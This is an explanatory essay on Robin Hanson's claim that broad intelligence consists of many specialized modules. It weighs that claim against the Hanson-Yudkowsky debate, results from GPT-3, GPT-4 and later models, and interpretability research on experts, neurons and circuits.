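# Robin Hanson's expectation of many specialized AI tools, and the general-purpose language models that came

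## What Hanson expected, and his reasons

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that machines will reach broad mental ability by accumulating a great many specific tools, and that no single general mechanism will supply most of it. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and the systems that followed look like a counterexample, because one fairly simple design and one training method give them a very wide range of uses. They are large language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. How much they weaken Hanson's view depends on which of his three claims is considered, since each could be right or wrong independently of the others. The composition claim is about what broad ability consists of, the architecture claim about how much a system's overall design matters,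 and the services claim about who will supply AI and in what form.

Hanson spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA before turning to economics, according to his George Mason University faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*. He describes that work as AI research. In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about "foom", the scenario in which one small AI project improves itself so fast that it soon outdoes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours. Hanson gave foom a small chance and was glad that somebody was working on it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and the transcript of a live rematch in 2011, where the audience split 45 to 40 in favor of Yudkowsky's side beforehand and 33 to 32 against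 it afterwards. Hanson developed his ideas about modules and architecture largely to explain why foom was unlikely, though people now read them as forecasts of what AI would look like.

### Many modules, none of them fully general

By "intelligence", Hanson means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them, rather than a single unified ability. In the 2011 debate, he compared it to whatever makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things not found in any one place. Yudkowsky thought a car was a better comparison, because a car is a single machine designed to do a job.

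Hanson's argument for the composition claim begins with the view that most of the value of tools of any kind lies in the specific ones. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he applies this to what people learn at school and on the job, to the know-how that helps companies, and to the advantages some nations have over others. He says a few tools are very general and very useful, but the many narrow ones are worth more in total. The measurements he mentions, though, are about innovations. Citation counts follow much the same distribution in every academic field, and the best locomotive of each period improved on the last mostly by small steps. These findings are decent evidence that progress comes in small pieces, but only indirect evidence about what a finished mind contains.

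Hanson argues that minds follow the same pattern. In his 2014 essay *Irreducible Detail*, he writes that the key to smarts is "having many not-fully-general tools". He also calls these tools modules, meaning parts of a mind or program that each do one limited kind of mental work and combine with others to do a task. Human brains contain many powerful modules and use many at once. Ordinary software similarly improves as programmers build up libraries of routines and find new ways to combine them.

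Hanson's prediction was that each module would serve a subtask that many jobs share, rather than one whole job. A plumber's wrenches, cutters and torch are similar, since most of them are used in both kitchens and bathrooms. A routine that puts a list in order helps a payroll program, a search engine and an airline's booking system, but is only one part of each. Hanson used sorting as an example in 2017, along with linear regression, a statistical method of prediction that uses a smaller tool, matrix inversion. A single system that practiced law, wrote software and planned holidays could therefore fit the composition claim, provided that many limited parts shared the work inside it.

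People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and it seems to be evidence for a single general ability and against the composition claim. Hanson replied in 2014 that tasks which each draw on many modules would produce a common factor anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind has 1,000 modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and that performance on each task is the average quality of a random 300 of them. Any two tasks then share about 90 modules, so scores on them correlate across people at about 90/300, or 0.3, even though no module is general. *g* therefore doesn't refute the composition claim, but it does little to support it either, since a single general ability would produce the same kind of correlation.

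Hanson concluded from these premises in 2014 that a system good at a wide range of tasks "probably needs thousands of good modules". This gave him a reason to doubt foom, because a small project could out-innovate the world across that range only if it had better versions of thousands of modules. He thought this was far beyond a project of the size that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets.

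Hanson's historical example, in the posts that he and Yudkowsky reprint, was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a skilled team and the right ideas years early, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not overtake anyone. Hanson thought this happened because effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

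In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson argues by analogy against expecting a theory of thinking that would make all those modules unnecessary. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the resources needed to learn the precise state of a physical system. Cryptographers expect no general method that breaks every code. Finance theory implies that hardly anyone can cheaply predict the returns on particular assets. In each field, a good general theory gives grounds for thinking that much of the detail can't be reduced to something simpler, and Hanson adds intelligence to the list. The analogy is loose, because the thermodynamic limit follows from physical law, while the claim about intelligence rests on what brains and software had looked like up to 2014. Hanson hedges, saying only that there "may well be" no powerful general theory of AI left to discover.

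### Content over architecture

Hanson also rejected the idea that the plan joining a mind's thousands of parts is the hard and valuable thing to find. In a December 2008 post, he defined a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important, least modular ones. His architecture claim is that architecture matters much less than accumulated detail and knowledge.

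Hanson drew partly on his own experience. He wrote in 2014 that in nine years of AI research he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He told AI Impacts that researchers drew box diagrams of their designs, but the good systems were mostly good because somebody had done a great deal of work to make the whole thing run. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage where Hanson extends the point to sixty years of AI research. Hanson adds there that new architecture proposals had become increasingly rare and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He stopped doing AI research in the early 1990s, before anyone could train neural networks on anything like the present scale.

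He also did some arithmetic on what foom would require. Twenty deep insights into architecture, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough for a program that starts out knowing almost nothing to overtake the whole world. And he saw no sign of such a series of insights, only a few recycled architectural ideas in systems "starved for content".

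Hanson admired the Cyc project for taking content seriously. Its founder, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified itself, improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat decided that it had stalled because it had too little knowledge. Since 1984 he and his team had been building Cyc, a store of everyday knowledge, largely by entering the knowledge by hand. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk about the project, Lenat said that computers lacked the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share and rely on. In December 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", but granted that it held only a small fraction of common sense.

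Five days later he dismissed the alternative, writing that the idea of creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" was "pure fantasy". Of everything Hanson wrote in the debate, this seems at first the hardest to reconcile with large language models. But he did not insist on hand-coding. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he explained that by content he meant not only facts like the capital of France, but anything within an architecture that helps it focus attention well. He said that anyone building an AI would have to get large parts of the "vast human content heritage" into it somehow. Training a network on an enormous body of human writing is arguably one way to do that.

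Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He expected that it could do nothing except some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that the same change would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. By 2011, Yudkowsky was treating Cyc's slow progress as evidence against the whole emphasis on content. Hanson answered that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format. He could well be right, but his answer makes it hard to say what failure of Cyc would have been evidence against his view.

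The argument resumed in October 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became better than any human player. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that architecture can matter a lot for a simple tool, and that AlphaGo Zero was a fine new one. But he wrote that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that the main difficulty in those systems is managing the complexity. He expected researchers to find other simple, general tools, and doubted that this one was the last they would need, or anywhere close to it.

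### What Hanson did not deny

The services claim is that AI will reach its users as many specific services, often from separate firms, rather than as a few broad agents. Hanson sketched such an industry in 2008, with paying customers, common standards and shared content. The engineer Eric Drexler described a similar but much fuller model in 2019.

Hanson thought general AI was possible, though people sometimes summarize these claims as saying it wasn't. In 2014 he called it plausible that machines would "eventually be better at pretty much all" mental tasks. After the 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he wrote that "Future superintelligences will exist", and he expected their broad abilities to come mainly from vast mental content and computing power. In the published transcript of that debate, someone asked whether a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could let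 its owner take over the world. Hanson had no doubt that it could, and he answered "Probably" when Yudkowsky held up a cell phone and asked about an object of that size.

In 2014 Hanson wrote that software might rival human abilities in centuries, and in 2019 he still put human-level AI at least a century away. That timeline now looks too long, but his three claims don't depend on it. Hanson disputed what broad systems would consist of and whether one project could build and supply them alone.

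### Yudkowsky's master trick

Yudkowsky claimed, against Hanson, that learning is at bottom one ability. For Hanson's argument to work, he said in 2011, "There has to be no master trick to learning or producing content." He thought history showed that there was one. His example was science, where people hit on a core insight, practiced it, and built specialized skills around it in a very short time by the standards of earlier civilizations. They didn't develop the experimental method for chemistry and then an unrelated method for biology. If he was right, a machine that could do original biology research at a human level would do it through a general ability to learn, and should also be able to learn chemistry and many other jobs. Yudkowsky guessed that building such a machine would take about ten more insights, each as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

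Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to their central disagreement when they discussed employees. Hanson said that about 70% of world income goes to pay creatures with brains, and asked how much of that pays for good general thinking and how much for knowledge of many particular things. He leaned towards the second, since workers are useful largely because they have learned a job from other people and from practice. Yudkowsky answered that the firm first needed some very smart people, and then taught them the job. Both descriptions are true of the same office, so the example could not settle the disagreement.

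Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why humans can do science and chimpanzees cannot. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans, yet nobody can raise one to be a scientist. He concluded that a modest change in the brain had opened up every field at once. Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture. He argued that once a species can pass on what it learns well enough, knowledge builds up over generations, and that crossing this threshold might have taken only small improvements in abilities such as imitation and control of the voice. He added that science needed enough people in contact with one another, not a new kind of brain. Yudkowsky conceded that nearly everyone in this argument was reasoning from a single sample.

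### The evidence Hanson said would count

In his 2017 reply, Hanson asked for more examples. He wrote that the best evidence on whether strong, broad systems need to be complex is how complex such systems actually are. The human brain is arguably one such system, and artificial ones would add to the evidence when they arrived. Until then, researchers could look at how complexity varies across the strongest and broadest systems they had. One capable program that ran mainly on one simple tool would be very little evidence.

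Hanson told AI Impacts that most programs spend most of their running time in a few lines of code. If brains are similar, 100 lines out of 100,000 might account for 90% of a brain's volume. A scientist who understood those 100 lines would know what the brain was doing most of the time, but would still be missing nearly everything it needs for rare situations. This is also why Hanson wanted to see AI do whole jobs. He said an artificial bee that performed the bee dance would be "cute", but he wanted to see one cope with life in a hive, including the parasites.

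Hanson never specified how to count complexity in a system that learns. The program that trains a neural network can be short, while the resulting network has an enormous number of parameters, the values that training sets. Whether the system counts as simple may therefore depend on whether the count includes what the network has learned. Hanson did recognize the importance of learning. He said in the interview that it would be "a different perspective" from his own if a machine learning system of the kind that existed in 2019 could do basically everything once it had enough size, data and computing power. In his view, a brain also holds a mass of special-purpose detail that no easy learning algorithm would find.

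Hanson said everyone agrees that architecture makes some difference, and the argument is over whether that difference is 1%, 10%, a factor of two or a factor of 100. Researchers could find out by building systems with different architectures, varying the effort put into each, and comparing the results. A 10% gain would be well worth having, but it would hardly change when powerful AI arrives or how big a change it brings. If the gain were a factor of 10 or 100, somebody could find a better architecture and suddenly be that far ahead of everyone else.

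## How one language model came to do many tasks

Eight months after Hanson's interview with AI Impacts, OpenAI published GPT-3, the first strong evidence that one large enough machine learning system might do nearly everything. Its training method can be written as a one-line formula.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the tokens that actually followed. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

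L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, xₜ is the token at position t, and p(…) is the probability the model gave that token, given the ones before it. Σₜ adds up the results over all T positions. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. The training program calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, makes a small change, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

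Suppose the training text includes these three sentences, and the model has reached the last word of each:

- The French for "red house" is "maison rouge".
- Four tickets at $12 each cost $48.
- Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

A model that has learned some French, some multiplication and some history of science will put more probability on "rouge", "48" and "1859" when they come next than a model that hasn't, so its loss will be lower. Nobody has to label the French example as translation or the multiplication as arithmetic. Training uses the same loss formula for all three sentences and adjusts the same set of parameters.

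*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a single training objective that was not customized for any task. What the model learned depended heavily on its training text. About 93% of the words were English, and GPT-3 translated into English far better than out of it. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, it scored 39.5 from Romanian to English but 21.0 in the other direction, where the best specially trained system scored 38.5.

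A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model has the skill, since a large network could have memorized the sentence. Brown and colleagues checked this for arithmetic. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit additions and roughly a tenth of five-digit additions. They searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. These results look more like the product of an unreliable procedure than of a memorized table. The procedure was plainly not the one children learn, which works for numbers of any length.

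### Setting a task in the prompt

Training of this kind produces a model that continues text. To get a particular job out of it, a user can write a text whose natural continuation is the result of that job. A shop that wants to sort its complaints might use this prompt:

```
The parcel came a week late. -> delivery
The zip broke on the first day. -> quality
You charged me twice. -> billing
The courier left the box in the rain. ->
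```

The most likely continuation is "delivery". Every probability in the formula depends on the earlier tokens, and here those tokens make a one-word label much more probable than, say, an apology to the customer. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

The format of the prompt alone can make a real difference to a model's score. In the LAMBADA test, the model supplies the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is missing, so an ordinary language model gives some probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example, and 86.4% with several.

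Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one it met in training. Their best evidence for learning comes from artificial puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to restore a word with random spaces and punctuation marks between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples and 67% of the time with 100. They thought such puzzles were unlikely to appear in the training text, but couldn't be certain. Examples did not help with every puzzle. Even with 100, GPT-3 restored reversed words less than 1% of the time.

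### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's parameters by training it further on examples of the job developers want it to do, often with the same next-token loss, applied to the desired answers. The drawback is that each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, so 100 specialized versions would need about 35 terabytes.

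Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. The method freezes an original matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A each hold 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.39% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

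With this method, Hu and colleagues matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on several models, including GPT-3. An add-on for GPT-3 could be as small as 35 megabytes, so the model and 100 add-ons would fit in about 354 gigabytes. They call the add-ons modules, but each one adapts the model to a whole task, whereas Hanson expected modules for subtasks that many jobs share. A rank of one or two could be enough, in matrices whose full rank was 12,288, which suggests that the shared model already had most of what a new task required.

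### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. Its design was nearly the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-2. Both are Transformers, networks of stacked layers that process each token using the tokens before it. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes, starting at 125 million parameters, and the loss fell smoothly as training used more computing power. They chose the exact number and width of the layers mainly to suit the hardware, because earlier work had found that these made little difference within a fairly broad range. We would expect that finding if Hanson's claim about architecture were right, although it comes from comparing only Transformers.

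They tested GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, in three conditions. It got an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many examples as fitted into a prompt of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). These are some of the few-shot scores:

| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
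| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| DROP | Read a passage and do arithmetic with it | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The TriviaQA result is impressive, since the earlier system was fine-tuned for the task and could search an index of 21 million documents. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance. The leading systems on DROP combined neural networks with symbolic components, which is close to what Hanson would have recommended. So in 2020 a fine-tuned specialist still usually scored higher. But GPT-3 slightly beat BERT-Large, a smaller model from 2018, on the SuperGLUE average, even though BERT-Large had 125,000 training examples from those tasks and GPT-3 had only 32 per task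 in its prompt.

Three years later, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier systems, including those trained for the specific test, on six of the seven academic benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The exception was again DROP, where it scored 80.9 against 88.4. OpenAI had forecast the model's final loss from much smaller training runs, using the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a, b and c are constants. Particular skills were harder to forecast. GPT-4 scored in the top fifth on many school and university exams but below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

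The most famous result was on a simulated bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and OpenAI put this at around the 90th percentile without giving a source. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the score came close to the 90th percentile only on charts for the February exam, when most candidates had failed in July. The score was at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time takers. Among those who passed, it was at the 45th or 48th percentile (the paper gives both figures), and at the 15th on the essays. GPT-4 was a much weaker candidate than OpenAI had suggested, but it still passed, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the exam.

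### Generalists against specialists

Google built Med-PaLM 2, a specialized medical model, from its general-purpose model PaLM 2. According to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Google fine-tuned PaLM 2 on medical material and added elaborate prompting. Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

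Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with a specially tuned model in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* With five fixed examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, less than the specially tuned model. They then developed a procedure called Medprompt. GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning for each question in the benchmark's training set, and the program keeps only the questions GPT-4 answers correctly. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar questions it kept and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the program uses the most common answer. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%.

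Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine, and it improved GPT-4's scores by about as much in fields such as law, accounting and philosophy. But it used each benchmark's training questions, so GPT-4 was not relying on general knowledge alone. GPT-4 may also have been a better model than PaLM 2. A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it came from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made this comparison using questions about reading biomedical papers critically, and found little difference between, for example, MedGemma and Gemma 3. For medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that specialist models often did better on the kinds of scan they had trained on, while general models were a good alternative for rarer kinds.

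Newer comparisons of the tools that doctors use have produced conflicting results. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that the generalist models did better. In the version published in Nature Medicine, Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions and the specialized tool OpenEvidence scored 89.6%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. One of the journal's referees thought the basic finding might be right, but wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the first version's design had "fundamental flaws".

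Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The main set of questions came from doctors who had asked them of OpenEvidence in their work. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7% of its comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly broke even, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1%. These questions and the survey emails came from OpenEvidence, which may have helped it, but it also led, by a smaller margin, on questions from a public benchmark. Its biggest advantage was in the quality of its sources, which matters to a doctor at work but hardly at all in a multiple-choice exam. OpenEvidence is itself a language model trained on medical literature, as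 Simon Spichak explains in an article for JMIR, a medical publisher. Its success therefore supports tailoring a language model to its users, rather than building a tool without one.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares OpenAI language models from a single family. All were trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to reason at length before answering. The general model o1 had a Codeforces rating of 1673. OpenAI then built a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Extra training on programming problems raised the rating to 1807, and a hand-designed strategy for choosing among many candidate programs raised it to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724 without that strategy.

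At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by how they behaved on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted at most 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, while a gold medal required about 360. The same number of submissions chosen at random would have averaged 156. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with a much simpler rule. It generated about 1,000 programs for each problem, submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate, and scored 395.64 points.

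This was not a controlled experiment, because o3 had more reinforcement learning and more recent training data than o1-ioi. OpenAI also did not report what o3 would have scored with the hand-designed strategy. Such strategies have remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought an openly available model to gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad by grouping and ranking its candidate programs in a similar way.

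OpenAI also noticed that o3 often wrote a slow, simple program first and used it to check the output of a faster one. This check did part of what the tests designed by OpenAI's engineers had done for o1-ioi. The technique was still needed, but o3 had learned it during training, so people no longer had to program it in.

### General models in late 2026

Earlier landmarks in AI, such as AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, each had one purpose. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that language models had one too, but that training them at scale unexpectedly gave them a vast range of others. By late 2026, a single model could do very different kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. The same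 model fills in online forms, analyzes scientific data and builds websites.

The evaluator METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The tasks focus on software engineering, so the horizon mainly measures progress in that field. METR has since reported that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

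High exam scores are also weak evidence that a model can do whole jobs. Nori and colleagues cautioned that GPT-4's medical exam results did not show it would be useful in practice, because multiple-choice questions leave out much of the range and complexity of the work. Martínez raised a similar doubt about the bar exam, because it does not cover any particular state's law and its multiple-choice questions are unlike a practicing lawyer's tasks.

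All of these tests judge a model by its output. They show that one training method can produce a very wide range of skills that nobody chose in advance, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's master trick than Hanson expected. But they don't settle the composition claim. The loss formula rewards anything that improves prediction, so a network could complete the sentences about the red house and the tickets with one general procedure or with thousands of limited ones.

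## Whether one trained model contains many specialized tools

Test scores can't distinguish between those two possibilities, so researchers have to look inside the models.

People who call a language model simple may mean its code, its training procedure or its learned parameters. A programmer can define a Transformer like GPT-3 in a few hundred lines, because every layer repeats the same few operations. The training procedure is short too. The parameters take up far more space, and no engineer wrote them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that models learn their own strategies during training, and that the company's developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

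Some of that bulk is irreducible detail in Hanson's sense, meaning that no clever design could remove it. Suppose a model has to store F unrelated facts, each with one of F possible answers. Picking out one answer takes log₂ F bits, so storing them all takes about F log₂ F bits, or about 20 million bits for a million facts. Knowing the capital of France doesn't help with the year of Darwin's book, so the total can't be reduced. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, cite experiments in which language models stored facts at close to the best possible rate. But they also found a formula that writes facts directly into part of a Transformer without any training, so one uniform mechanism can hold them all. A big store of facts therefore supports Hanson's emphasis on content much more than his claim about many different tools.

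### Mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have parts that developers call experts, which sounds like what Hanson had in mind. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. For each token, the router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

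y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output. The weight is zero for every expert the router doesn't select.

Training adjusts the experts and the router together, without anyone assigning the experts their subjects. In 2024, Mistral AI found that its Mixtral model sent biology and philosophy papers to nearly the same mix of experts, and that the clearer patterns followed syntax, such as indentation in computer code. The Allen Institute for AI found more specialization by subject in its OLMoE model, where certain experts handled an unusually large share of tokens from scientific papers or code.

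GPT-3 was broad without being divided into experts, so experts don't account for the breadth of language models. Developers use experts mainly to save computing power, because each token passes through only part of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving in training at about a factor of two, based on earlier studies. If language models contain Hanson's modules, those modules are probably smaller than an expert.

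### What individual neurons do

An MLP consists of many neurons. Each neuron calculates one number for the current token, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's running representation of that token. For years, many researchers thought that most neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things and were impossible to interpret. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

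Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7% have two related jobs. Neurons also pick up new uses during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Models with and without experts looked roughly similar. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

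In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that one neuron in the model Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does the same job for two unrelated subjects, much as one sorting routine can serve a payroll program and an airline. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were more spread out, and they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, though most of these neurons had some connection with the fact.

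Hanson expected a mind to use many modules at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one mixture-of-experts model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and got more mixed results. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons they needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So larger models do use more parts at once, as Hanson would have expected, though a neuron that promotes one word is much less than a tool for a whole subtask.

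### Circuits that several tasks share

Circuits, groups of parts that carry out a step together, are closer to what Hanson meant by modules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. For a given prompt, they mapped which internal features influenced which others, then altered some features to see whether the output changed as predicted from the map. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin".

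The model used something like a lookup table for addition. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. The same circuitry was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. This is very close to Hanson's description of a module, a limited routine that unrelated jobs share.

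The results on language are harder to classify. When the prompt asked for the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues could separately change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word or the language, so the model was combining separable parts. But the parts for "opposite" and "small" worked across languages, and such circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. If better models generally have more general parts, that favors Yudkowsky, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence that they do.

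The strongest evidence for general machinery comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which identified a set of internal patterns in Claude, the "workspace", that many tasks can draw on. Once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the workspace, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced mental abilities. Difficult tasks therefore rely heavily on one shared part of the model, though fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly work without it.

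### Parts that nobody had to build

A trained model contains a great many limited parts and some quite general ones, so Hanson's claim about composition holds up fairly well as a description. But he also used it to argue that a small project could never produce better versions of thousands of modules. This makes sense if each module takes a separate effort to build. In a language model, a single training run produces all of them together, and the developers don't need to know which ones the model will need. New skills may not require new parts either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

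The claim is also rather easy to satisfy, because any large network trained on varied text will probably have parts that respond to different things, and researchers who look for limited parts will find some. Hanson never said how limited a module has to be, and nobody has counted the modules in a language model. He would have been clearly wrong if the same parts did nearly all the computation on every task, but the models researchers have examined don't work that way.

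### How much architecture matters

Gundlach and colleagues ran something close to the experiment Hanson had proposed to measure the effect of architecture. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They measured the gain as how many times more computing power the older design needs to reach the same level of performance.

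They trained small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results for each design. Some of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. Suppose the rest falls as aC^(−α) for LSTMs and as bC^(−β) for Transformers. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Gundlach and colleagues found a larger exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs, so the gain from switching to Transformers grows with the size of the training run. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. The gain was a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. When they extended the curves to the computing power of leading models in 2023, the gain from LSTMs to early Transformers was a factor of 352.

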